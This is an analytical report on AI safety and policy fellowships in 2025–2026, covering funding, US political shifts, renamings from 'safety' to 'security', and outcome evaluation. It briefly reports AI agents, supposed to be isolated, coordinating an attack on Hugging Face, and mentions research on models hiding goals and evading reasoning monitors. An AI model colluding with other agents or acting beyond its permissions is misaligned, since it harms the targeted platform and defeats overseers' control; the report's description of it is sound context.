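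There is less evidence for the influence of funders. Rocket and colleagues say the number of scholars depends on funding, which depends partly on "funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program", so a donor who likes governance could increase the number of governance scholars without asking for it. But MATS was short of money in winter 2023–24 and not for the following summer, and Kidd still named mentors as the main obstacle. Akash thought funders might oppose a large shift to governance.

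Applicants without technical training look more like a result of the change than a cause. In 2024 interpretability still attracted the most interest from applicants, according to Kidd, and MATS widened its entry requirements only after it started looking for governance mentors. In summer 2026, when MATS had two governance tracks, 584 of its 2,203 applicants chose at least one of them. For autumn, MATS specifically invited policy professionals with experience in areas such as national security and US–China relations.

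## New programs under a changed US government, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order in January 2025, and his administration soon dismissed many of the technologists agencies had hired to carry it out. Most fellowships outside government still kept growing. Some began to call themselves bipartisan or conservative, and several took on more people who already knew how government worked, including a few who had recently left it.

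### Dismissals in early 2025

By October 2024, the White House had reported 250 hires from its AI talent surge. According to Lawfare, the task force running the surge planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025. But TIME reported in April 2025 that most of the people already hired had quickly lost their jobs. Earlier that month, the new administration had told every agency to find and hire more people with AI experience.

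New federal employees are fairly easy to dismiss during their probationary period, so people hired in a recent AI hiring drive were especially vulnerable. According to The Independent, some of them lost their jobs after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency took over the US Digital Service. Others lost theirs when Musk closed a technology office at the General Services Administration.

The Presidential Innovation Fellows program is the best-documented case of fellows losing their posts. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* reports that the dismissals of February 2025 also included fellows from this program. It is unclear how many were dismissed, or how many of those came from the AI class of 11 that had started the previous summer. The program survived, and in April 2026 GSA named 17 new fellows at ten agencies.

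The US Digital Corps also survived, and its largest class yet graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so the graduates were probably the junior technologists who had started in August 2024, many of them on AI projects. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, told them that "this government has starved for talent". He was right about the shortage, but the government had also recently dismissed many talented employees.

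It's harder to tell what happened to privately paid fellows. Their funding may have protected some of them, since an agency saves nothing on salary by ending a placement that Horizon or TechCongress pays for. Neither organization appears to have published a count of placements that ended early.

The American and British safety institutes continued under new names. The administration had planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent, and Axios reported that this might "gut" the institute. Now called CAISI, it still tests models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. The British government said its renamed institute would focus on security risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Fellows who wanted to test models for dangerous abilities could therefore still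 hope for a government job in either country, but those concerned mainly with discrimination had less reason to apply.

### GovAI comes to Washington

GovAI's seasonal fellowship had always been based in Britain until 2025, when GovAI announced an American edition. The first call for applications, *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, offered $18,000 for three months in Washington. The next, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, raised the stipend to $21,000. GovAI now plans two Washington cohorts a year, each with about 20 people. Unlike the London fellowship, the Washington fellowship is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

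The research program hardly changed between the two calls, but GovAI described it differently. In the first, GovAI welcomed "a broad set of political perspectives". In the second, it called the fellowship "bipartisan" in the opening sentence and promised "good-faith engagement across political lines". GovAI also added the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) to its list of places where staff and alumni had worked. It removed "AI regulation" from its list of specialties and added "AI public policy".

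Some of this was surely practical, since a fellow who wants a job in a Republican administration or with a Republican committee does better with a fellowship that Republicans don't regard as hostile. The change may also have affected who applied, but GovAI hasn't published the political balance of its cohorts, so the wording is most of the evidence.

GovAI also began teaching people who already had policy jobs. Its U.S. AI Policy Program ran from September to December 2026 for staff in government and think tanks. Participants did three hours of reading a week and attended a two-hour evening session. In Zwetsloot's experience, policy people can often learn the basics of AI fairly easily, and a course like this doesn't require them to quit a job or find a host office.

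The Applied Track serves another group that research fellowships tend to miss. For summer 2027, GovAI advertised a London version for people with experience in fundraising, events, communications or issue advocacy, and for researchers who want to leave research. Past projects have come from the grantmakers Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, and from the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety.

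GovAI's researchers explain research to policymakers themselves, so GovAI directs people who want to do this work to the Research Track.

### IAPS takes more former officials

The IAPS fellowship stayed about the same size from 2025 to 2026, but the number of senior fellows doubled from five to ten. *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people and *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28. The call for spring 2027 allows for up to 45.

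Several of these fellows had worked at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. That year's IAPS cohort included Andrea Fiegl, who had directed USAID's Office of Global Trends and Technology, and Craig Jolley, who had worked there on AI policy. Michelle Parker, who had led the agency's digital strategy, and Kristina Kempkey, another former USAID official, joined in 2026. Their biographies don't say why they left the agency. But the fellowship offers three paid months with a mentor and a desk in Washington, which could be a good way for an expert who has just lost a government job to stay in the field.

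Other fellows came from governments that were still hiring. Jack He had helped set up Australia's AI Safety Institute, and Ben Carroll was working on national-security policy at the British one. IAPS also still accepted beginners, including Randy Chang, a second-year undergraduate in the same cohort.

Senior fellows in IAPS's 2027 round receive $24,000 and others $18,000, plus $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. All fellows start with two weeks in Washington, where they meet their mentors and other experts in the field, and then spend ten weeks on their projects. IAPS says more than half of its last cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks.

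Some of the work focuses on state policy. Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior Army personnel official, worked with the nonprofit The Future Society on implementing state AI safety laws.

### Conservative and cross-party programs

FAI started its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship in June 2025 as a six-week course and later extended it to eight weeks. It has little in common with a Horizon placement. Fellows keep their jobs, meet once a week over lunch or dinner, go on a weekend retreat and write a two-page memo with help from a mentor. They can receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics office allows it. They don't need prior technical knowledge.

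FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 fellows in the first two cohorts. Fifteen worked for a member or committee of Congress, including three on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Others worked for Todd Young, who had helped run the Senate's AI forums, and Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing AI companies. Many fellows presumably had these jobs already, so we shouldn't credit the fellowship with them, but the list does show that it reaches people who work on legislation.

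Another fellow was Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, whose report attacked the network around Coefficient Giving, a donor associated with effective altruism.

The curriculum covers chips and competition with China, energy, defense, and the effects of AI on jobs. A session called "Safety & Family" is about children. Speakers have included the chief technology officer of Palantir and the National Security Council's senior director for cyber. The eight-week program could still address extreme risks, but it probably doesn't focus on them.

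FAI has also looked for people to help build such programs. It runs a stream inside MATS, and MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists "center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among the possible projects.

Horizon, which critics had portrayed as a vehicle for one donor's views, now also works with FAI. The two run a free three-day workshop in Washington for people considering an AI policy career. Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* reports that 42 people attended in 2025 and that nearly 90% left more excited about policy work, though a free trip to meet interesting people tends to have that effect. Participants now have ties to the White House science office, CAISI and Heritage, among others. A separate AI Policy Leadership Network is meant for senior staff.

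### Horizon in 2025

Horizon reported in its review of 2025 that applications had tripled. The cohort had 27 fellows, more than either of the first two classes, but places grew much less than applications. The dismissals may have deterred some people from seeking government work, but if so, something else more than made up for it, perhaps the growing attention to AI or a weak job market for young technologists.

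The review also counts more than 150 career moves across all of Horizon's programs, which is a very different measure from the number of fellows placed. Even in summer 2026, Horizon had only a little over 100 fellows and alumni in total, so people who attended something shorter, such as a workshop, must have made many of the moves. Some of them might have changed jobs without it.

Horizon launched one of the shorter programs, the Career Accelerator, in April 2025. It is part-time and remote, and offers mentoring, grants of up to $100,000 and help with applications. According to *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a Horizon job advertisement from early 2026, the second cohort had 45 participants and Horizon had approved 15 grants. Horizon hoped to reach 100 to 150 people a year.

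The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) describes the program as suited to, for example, mid-career professionals who need money to cover 3 to 12 months between jobs, or professors who want to do policy projects without leaving their university. Horizon's fellowship is a better fit for people who mainly want a full-time placement. The Accelerator can grow more easily than the fellowship because Horizon doesn't have to place every participant in an office or pay their salary for a year.

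### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The White House responded with an executive order on AI and security and a memorandum on AI in national security. Agencies had new work to do, and Horizon launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship to send them experienced people quickly.

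Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the new duties. The Treasury will lead a clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. The National Security Agency will decide which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to make them "covered frontier models". NIST will only be consulted. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, must help write the secret test that informs the NSA's decision, although it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon was right about the shortage, but the government had recently caused some of it.

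The Horizon Institute for Public Service's AI Rapid Response Fellowship saves time mostly by choosing people who need less preparation. Ogar (2026) reprints the details in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*.

| | Horizon Fellowship, 2027 class | AI Rapid Response Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | August 30, 2026 | July 22, 2026 |
| Start | Usually summer 2027 | As soon as possible |
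| Hosts | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Executive branch only |
| Usual experience | From students to people with 12 or more years | 2–6 years or more; 10–15 or more for senior fellows |
| Preparation | Part-time training from January to March | Fellows should be useful "from day one" |
| Pay | $78,000 to over $190,000 | $170,000 to over $200,000; from $250,000 for senior fellows |

A regular fellow waits about nine months or more between the deadline and the first day of work. Horizon planned to assess Rapid Response applicants in the weeks after the July deadline and then move them straight into offices.

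Security clearances can make this timetable impossible to meet, because the full clearance needed for intelligence work, such as engineering at the NSA, can take a year or more. Horizon therefore prefers people who have held a clearance before. Others have a few faster options, because some work at the Treasury, the Energy Department and NIST is unclassified.

A former government hacker with five years at a security company is a better fit than a new graduate or a machine-learning researcher who would first need to learn what a federal agency does. Many fellows will be returning to government, so this is only loosely an entry program. The pay also raises Zwetsloot's earlier worry about attracting people who would never accept a government salary. But experienced security engineers are expensive, and an agency facing a deadline may not mind if one leaves after a year.

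### Incidents in summer and elections in November

Horizon was taking applications for Rapid Response before the best-known AI incident of 2026 became public. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a bipartisan group of House members pressed their leaders to act on AI risks (Camden 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*).

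The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy nonprofit, drew the clearest link between the incidents and an entry program. On October 26 it announced a class of AI safety fellows chosen from 3,700 applicants. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) cites both Mythos and the Hugging Face attack as reasons that once-hypothetical dangers now looked real.

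FAS fellows arrive with a policy idea and spend five months, part-time, trying to get it adopted. They receive $5,000 and approach decision-makers without joining an office. Subjects in this class include biosecurity and evaluating models before the government uses them. FAS had run a similar program with the Aspen Institute from January to June 2025, so the incidents are not why the program exists. The incidents may well have increased applications, but many people could have applied before they heard about Hugging Face.

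The most concrete development in Congress was the decision by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to hire a fellow who will work only on AI, starting when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, writes that no other House member appears to directly employ someone to work only on AI. Other offices assign AI to a staffer who also covers several other subjects.

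About a month before OpenAI revealed its agents' role in the attack, Moran had already introduced a bill to require AI companies to report security breaches. He also has good reason to want his own expert, because committee staff supply much of the technical knowledge in Congress and he doesn't sit on the main committees that write AI laws.

The elections on November 3 made this more pressing for Republicans. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The majority party hires most committee staff, so Democrats will choose most of the AI experts who work for committees. Some of FAI's alumni could lose their jobs or have to work for the minority, and fellows with Democratic contacts may be in greater demand.

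More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice. A new House committee on AI would need staff, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one because they wanted to keep the subject for themselves. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, had asked the new Congress to set such standards. According to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due around the start of February.

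By December, no major fellowship had visibly changed its plans because of the election, as there had hardly been time. Horizon's deadline was in August and FAI's in October, and GovAI's Washington deadline came less than three weeks after the vote. The first real sign of new demand may be which offices want Horizon's fellows when matching begins in April.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had supported doctoral and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, including some working on US-China AI governance. It took no applications in autumn 2026. The institute's *Fellowships* describes this as a pause to rethink the program and gives no date for its return. It doesn't mention the government as a reason, so the pause probably shouldn't count as a political effect.

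### Did "safety" give way to "security"?

The best comparison is between calls for applicants from 2022 to early 2025 and those from later years.

| Program | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's fellowship, later Horizon's | "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" (2022) | "Emerging technology policy"; "AI security" for Rapid Response (2026) |
| TechCongress | AI Safety Fellowship (2024) | AI Security Fellowship |
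| FAS | "AI safety issues" (for January 2025) | "Frontier AI safety issues" (2026) |
| GovAI in Washington | "A broad set of political perspectives" (2025) | "Bipartisan" (2026) |
| FAI | Conservative AI Policy Fellowship (2025) | Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship (late 2026) |

The word "security" became more common among programs that need the federal government to accept their fellows. Other organizations adopted it too. MATS put it in its name, and the Center for AI Safety now houses a Frontier Security Institute, whose first fellows include a former Navy destroyer captain. But FAS kept "safety" in the title of its fellowship through both rounds. Its fellows don't need a job in an agency, so FAS risks less by using a word the administration dislikes.

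The case is weaker for the word "innovation". Horizon and FAI put it in the title of their workshop, and IAPS promises to "protect innovation" while dealing with large risks. But GovAI already listed "barriers to innovation" among its specialties in 2025, and its call that year didn't describe its own work as AI safety. The big change at GovAI was the promise of bipartisanship.

FAI has renamed its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship, but the program is still for conservatives. *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship 2027 in Washington, DC* (Molla, 2026) still advertised it under the old name on September 29. The later version, FAI's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, changes the heading "AI Competition" to "SI Competition" but still covers chips, export controls and China under it.

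TechCongress also mostly changed its labels. Rapid Response is a little different. Horizon's list of useful expertise for the program includes AI evaluations and biosecurity, which any safety institute would want, as well as intelligence analysis and US–China policy. The list omits fairness, civil rights and alignment research, though an alignment researcher might qualify through experience with evaluations.

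"Security" usually suggests a human enemy, such as a spy or a criminal, while "safety" also covers a system that does harm without anyone intending it. An agency that hires only for security would still want to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, which the AI agents carried out, but it might not hire anyone who can explain why they did it.

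## Whether the technical and policy routes stayed connected

MATS and ERA train governance fellows in the same class as technical ones, while Horizon and TechCongress prepare people for policy offices in Washington. The two routes could still be connected in at least four ways: people on both might share applications and training, have the same supervisors or host offices, do projects that need both kinds of skill, or start on one route and move to the other. One of these links can exist without the others. For example, a governance fellow could spend ten weeks alongside interpretability researchers without using any of their technical knowledge.

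### Shared applications and training

MATS has the most fully shared admissions process, with one first-stage application for all seven of its tracks. Applicants can choose several tracks. In summer 2026, when there were five, 2,203 applicants made 3,465 track choices, or about 1.6 each, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

Those totals don't show how many people were open to both routes, because someone who chose two technical tracks, such as Empirical and Theory, also counts twice.

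In its call, MATS asks policy professionals for the "technical literacy to engage with AI systems" but doesn't ask technical researchers to know how a government works. That may be reasonable, because a policy fellow who misunderstands the technology will get the policy wrong, while an interpretability researcher can do good work without knowing how legislation is made. But it means that policy fellows learn more about the technical work than technical fellows learn about policy.

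ERA mixes technical and policy fellows more evenly. Its *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a single class of 24, with 7 in technical safety, 8 in technical governance and 9 in AI governance. The two governance groups make up 71% of the class, the same share as in the earlier class of 28.

The dedicated policy programs recruit technical people but don't train them alongside safety researchers. Horizon's course is about government and policy work, and IAPS describes its fellowship as a way to strengthen "practical policy skills". An engineer in either program will meet many people learning policy, and perhaps other engineers, but probably nobody spending the same three months on technical safety research, such as looking for deception in a language model.

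### Supervisors and host offices

The UK AI Security Institute appears on both routes more often than any other host. Its staff have supervised at MATS, and in summer 2026 staff members Rob Kirk and Alex Souly worked with Cath Ge-Wang, a fellow in ERA's technical safety group, on tests for misaligned behavior in deployed models. On the policy side, that year's IAPS class included institute staff member Ben Carroll and Tom Steer, who had advised the institute on testing models for misuse. Trainees from the two routes could therefore end up as colleagues there.

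ERA also names 27 former fellows and their employers. Three are at the British institute, one (Gabriel Mukobi) is at the American one, four are at GovAI and two are at RAND. People from one program can therefore go on to work for both sorts of employer, but ERA picked those 27 from more than 200 fellows, so we can't infer from the list how often this happens.

The technical and policy routes overlap much less in Congress. TechCongress placed all 15 of its 2026 fellows with members or committees, where legislative staff direct the work. Nine of the fellows have subjects that explicitly include AI. The others work on subjects such as data privacy, energy and export controls, and one, La Chiara Landrum, is helping the House Appropriations Committee track its proceedings. The past hosts named in Horizon's call include DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but the rest are government departments,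 congressional committees and think tanks. A technical fellow in one of these offices may have no colleagues there who have trained a model.

The supervisors shared by the technical and policy tracks are mostly at safety institutes and a few think tanks that do technical work. This link is fairly new, because the institutes didn't exist before 2023.

### Projects that need both kinds of skill

Policymakers sometimes need engineers, as with watermarks, which are signals hidden in AI-generated content that people don't notice but a detector can find. Governments liked the idea, but Reuel and colleagues warned that it was unclear whether existing methods would do what policymakers wanted or keep working as models improved. Lawyers can draft a watermark requirement, but they need engineers to test whether rewording the text removes the mark.

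Reuel and colleagues divide technical AI governance into six kinds of task. Operationalization, which means turning a legal or ethical aim into a concrete technical requirement, most obviously needs both technical and policy skills. Suppose a law bans models that give "substantial help" with biological weapons. A tester can't apply it until somebody decides how much help is substantial. A biologist can say what a novice would find difficult, but biologists alone shouldn't decide how much additional risk the public should accept.

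The paper mostly asks technical people to do work that is useful to policy. Its guide matches open problems to seven kinds of reader, including cryptographers and hardware engineers but no lawyers or political scientists. The policy brief at the end does ask policymakers to work closely with technical experts. It also asks safety institutes to do their own research on technical governance, beyond the model evaluations they already run.

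Later research on treaties combines technical and policy skills more closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from possible policy goals. For each goal, it considers several ways to check that countries comply, whether the technology exists, and whether inspectors could use it in practice. It does not cover how to enforce an agreement or share its benefits. It also acknowledges that international cooperation might be unnecessary if, for example, export controls and very strong security preserved an American lead.

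*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which appeared a month later, draws on interviews with experts, and its long appendices deal mainly with engineering problems. But it also covers what to do when an inspection gives an ambiguous result. For example, a data center might use 8% more electricity than its declared work should need. An engineer can estimate how often a faulty meter or an inefficient cooling system would explain the difference. Someone else then has to decide whether to accuse a nuclear-armed rival of cheating. If neither understands the other's problem, the inspection will be of little use.

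*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the idea to limits on research itself. Verifying those limits looks harder than counting chips, because people can make progress on an idea without a large data center. The paper acknowledges that its methods could be used harmfully or help somebody evade the rules, but says its own contribution to those risks is small enough to be worth it.

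A small group of people took part in several of these efforts, linking the training programs to the research. Onni Aarne of IAPS and Mukobi both co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Aarne also gave feedback on the July 2025 paper, as did Aris Richardson, a former ERA fellow now at RAND.

Fellows do this kind of work too. Joshua Obayomi, a computer science and mathematics undergraduate in ERA's 2026 class, asked whether reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards, makes it cheaper to train a model across many separate sites. If it does, a treaty that sends inspectors only to the largest data centers could miss an important training run. Prakriti Bandhan, a lawyer, worked on how companies should decide which systemic risks are acceptable under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

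ERA put both of them under technical governance, along with Mia Baker, whose project was on British labor policy. ERA used the label loosely, as it did for its earlier class, so counting technical governance fellows would overstate how many do technical work. In most of these projects, either one person has to supply both technical and policy skills, or an engineer writes for policymakers who may never read the result. There is little evidence of engineers and policy fellows working as a team.

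### The backgrounds of the 2026 IAPS fellows

The biographies of the 28 fellows that IAPS lists for 2026 show how many technical people reach a policy program. The figures below are this reference's own count. A fellow counts as technical if they have a degree, research project or job in computing, engineering, mathematics, data science or natural science, and as policy if they have one in law, policy, government, the military, social science or philosophy. A fellow can count as both. Unfinished degrees count, but interests and the IAPS fellowship itself don't.

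| Earlier training or work | Senior fellows | Other fellows | All | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and related fields only | 8 | 7 | 15 | 54% |
| Technical only | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14% |
| Both | 2 | 7 | 9 | 32% |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 28 | 100% |

Nearly half the class, 13 of 28, had some technical background. A few people are hard to classify, including Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot with an engineering degree, and Hanyu Chwe, a data scientist who did computational social science research. They are in the "both" row, but moving them to the technical row would still leave 13 people with a technical background.

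Eleven of the 18 ordinary fellows had a technical background, but only 2 of the 10 senior fellows did. The younger technical people might become senior policy people in time, which was the theory behind placing people early. Or IAPS might value senior fellows for their government experience, which few engineers have. Data from one class isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Most of the 13 had studied or worked in ordinary computing, engineering or science, which isn't the same as having been on the technical route into AI safety research. Only three mention earlier training or a fellowship connected with AI alignment: Severin Field at MATS, Matteo Bulloni in an alignment seminar, and Maximus Rafla at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Kristina Kempkey had also done research at MATS, but she came from more than twenty years in national security and foreign policy, so she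 is better evidence of MATS's governance work than of engineers changing route.

GovAI's Washington fellowship seems to attract a similar mixture. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 16 fellows from various professions and academic disciplines. GovAI says some went into "entirely new intellectual territory", while others extended earlier work.

### How often people change routes

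Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best published data on movement between programs. Clay collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. These are the ten strongest links he found:

| Pair of programs | People who did both |
|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
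| GovAI and IAPS | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA (a technical training program) | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |
| Apart and SPAR | 5 |
| GovAI and Pivotal | 4 |
| MATS and Talos | 4 |

The pairs of programs that shared the most alumni were mostly both technical or both policy-focused. MATS and GovAI had the most alumni in the data, 218 and 118, but the pair isn't in the table, so they shared at most four. ERA, with 84 alumni, shared 13 with GovAI. At that rate, MATS would have shared about 34.

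These numbers are incomplete. Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to list a short or less competitive program. IAPS has only a dozen alumni in the data. The numbers also count only moves between fellowships, so they miss anyone who crossed from MATS straight to a job in a Senate office. Still, if many people were using fellowships to move from technical research into policy, MATS and GovAI would be the most likely place to see it.

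Individual careers show that the technical and policy routes can stay connected, and Field's move from MATS to IAPS is the clearest example. His master's thesis used interpretability to find and change the parts of a language model responsible for particular abilities. He came to policy interested in export controls and in how someone could secretly tamper with a model, and his technical knowledge is directly useful for both.

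Zoe Tzifa-Kratira moved from technical work to policy and back. She has a master's degree in AI, with a thesis on how a model's internal structure develops and how well the model resists attack. As a Talos fellow, she then worked on policy for a technical problem: developers can currently monitor some models by reading their written reasoning, but future models may reason in numbers that people can't read. At ERA she returned to experiments, designing a test of whether models will hide goals given to them in their instructions.

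Calvin Duff took much longer. He built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at a NASA research center, then spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including postings in Zimbabwe and Hong Kong. He returned to AI through a GovAI fellowship, where he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. In 2026 he became a senior fellow at IAPS. The fellowships can hardly be credited with connecting the two halves of his career, since he had left technical work a decade earlier for unrelated reasons.

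None of the three left a career in AI safety research for a permanent government job, which is what people usually imagine when they talk about moving technical talent into policy. The closest example from the placement programs is Victoria Houed, though TechCongress recruited her as a technologist, not an AI safety researcher. After her TechCongress year, she went to the Commerce Department, where, according to Roll Call, she helped shape AI policy and strategy. In 2025 she helped start a nonprofit that works on government effectiveness.

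### Outcome rates and the numbers behind them

Programs prefer to advertise the share of their alumni who get good jobs. These rates are high, but it's often hard to find out how many people they're based on.

| Program | Claimed rate | People behind the rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2026 | Over 90% of alumni | No exact number | A full-time policy or government job, in any technology field |
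| TechCongress, early 2026 | Two-thirds of graduates | 140 people placed so far | Work in public service or nonprofits |
| MATS, spring 2026 | 80% of alumni from before 2025 | No number for those years; 527 alumni in total | Work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 75% of alumni from before 2026 | No number | Work in AI alignment, transparency or security |

Horizon's alumni count is the hardest to pin down. In its latest call, reprinted by Binghamton University, Horizon mentions a community of more than 100, but that includes current fellows. In its 2025 call, copied on the job site Rise, it refers to "dozens of alumni". If there were 50, "over 90%" would mean at least 46 people, and each person who left policy would lower the rate by two points.

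TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, says two-thirds of its fellows stayed in government or nonprofits, which would be about 93 of 140 people. Because the rate combines the two, we can't tell how many stayed in government, which was the original point of bringing technologists there.

MATS's rate could have fallen from 80% to 75% without alumni leaving the field. The later figure includes people who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find a job, and MATS also described the field differently. If the 2025 fellows made up a third of the later group and the older alumni stayed at 80%, a rate of 65% among the 2025 fellows would produce the whole drop.

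*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of survey respondents were working on alignment. The 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni of the first four programs, which implies about 157 alumni. About 56 respondents said they worked on alignment. If none of the 85 alumni who didn't respond were doing so, the true rate was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to fill in a survey. In its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS warned that people who choose to respond are heavily skewed toward successful alumni.

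Clay roughly estimates that 80% of alumni across his nine fellowships still work in AI safety. He says he made the estimate quickly and without a formal definition.

These rates also can't show whether the routes are connected. If a MATS fellow moves from interpretability to a congressional committee's AI team, she counts as working in AI safety both before and after. A Horizon fellow who came from safety research counts the same as one who came from biotechnology. To measure movement between the routes, a program would need to publish what each person did before the fellowship and what they do now, using the same categories for both.

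### What would have happened without the program?

Even a perfect survey would only record where alumni went. To see why that isn't the same as what a program caused, compare two hypothetical programs with 100 fellows each:

| Hypothetical fellows | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| In policy jobs two years later | 90 | 50 |
| Would have had such jobs anyway | 80 | 10 |
| In policy because of the program | 10 | 40 |

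Program A takes people who have worked in Washington and have impressive references, while Program B takes engineers who have never thought about government. Program A's advertisement would look much better, but Program B put four times as many new people into policy.

Even Program B's 40 may overstate what it added to the field. If employers would have filled 30 of those jobs with equally good candidates, the program improved only ten hires, although all 40 fellows changed careers. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, distinguishes between changing a person's career and adding to the field. She thinks the second is harder to measure because someone has to ask the employers.

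Thomas-Walters, who evaluates programs professionally but is new to AI safety, examined 17 training programs, including MATS, ERA, Talos, BlueDot and Horizon. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Talos gave a full count for its claim of 70% (58 of 83 alumni), but she found that count only in an appeal for donations.

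She also noticed that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without the program, though being willing to take part unpaid doesn't mean they could have found a mentor on their own.

Her proposed study would compare people who just got in with people who just missed. Programs already have application scores, and public profiles often show who works in AI safety 18 months later. Past applicants would have to consent to this use of their scores, or the program would need some other legal basis. The comparison works best when the ranking near the cutoff is mostly luck, and there is some evidence that it is. In MATS's analysis of three earlier cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

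MATS already has a plausible comparison group in its waiting list, but far too few people on it chose a governance track for a study of policy training. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on the waiting list after at least one mentor had ranked them. Only 13 to 18 of those 63 had chosen a governance track, depending on how many chose both governance tracks.

Horizon would have the same problem with its own applicants. If 27 of 30 fellows ended up in policy, compared with 21 of 30 applicants who just missed selection, the rates would be 90% and 70%. With groups that small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 points. Policy programs would have to combine several years of applicants, and probably applicants from several programs, to narrow that range.

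In the comments, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the program mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, which a comparison of final careers would miss. In a MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters replied that a study could also measure the time to someone's first job.

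Kidd also opposed another commenter's suggestion to choose fellows at random, because mentors volunteer and only want the strongest applicants. That objection doesn't apply to a retrospective study of people MATS has already rejected. A better objection is that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a program's value, and a study of borderline applicants provides little evidence about them. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help, which is plausible but would need testing.

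Rejected applicants often try again. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times, and others presumably get into another fellowship. A study that counted these people as untrained would underestimate the effect of training.

Funders may know more than they have published. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal studies of MATS's impact. We can't tell whether any of them included rejected applicants.

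### Should the two routes train together?

The best argument for joint training is that technical and policy fellows make mistakes the other group could catch. A policy fellow who has watched someone get around a model's safeguards in ten minutes will be slower to write a rule that depends on them. A researcher who knows that a regulator has three inspectors and no budget won't design an audit that needs forty people.

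Lars Erik Schonander came to a similar conclusion from the policy side. He told Roll Call that he had briefed congressional staff before his TechCongress year, and that it felt odd to recommend policy when he had never worked in Congress. If someone who already worked on policy felt that way, a machine-learning researcher probably has even more to learn.

Joint programs also help people find out what they are good at. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. The field seems to be short of senior mentors and experienced managers, not junior researchers. Some of those graduates would do more good in operations or policy engagement than as one of hundreds of applicants for a research position, and they are more likely to discover this if they have met someone who does that work.

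Technical and policy work require quite different skills, and the skills vary even within technical research. MATS found that interpretability mentors tended to choose applicants for mathematics and research skills, while mentors in oversight and control gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. A committee aide mostly needs to write clearly on short deadlines and get along with people who disagree. Ten weeks is a short time to learn one of these jobs, and a program that split the time equally between them might leave fellows unable to do either.

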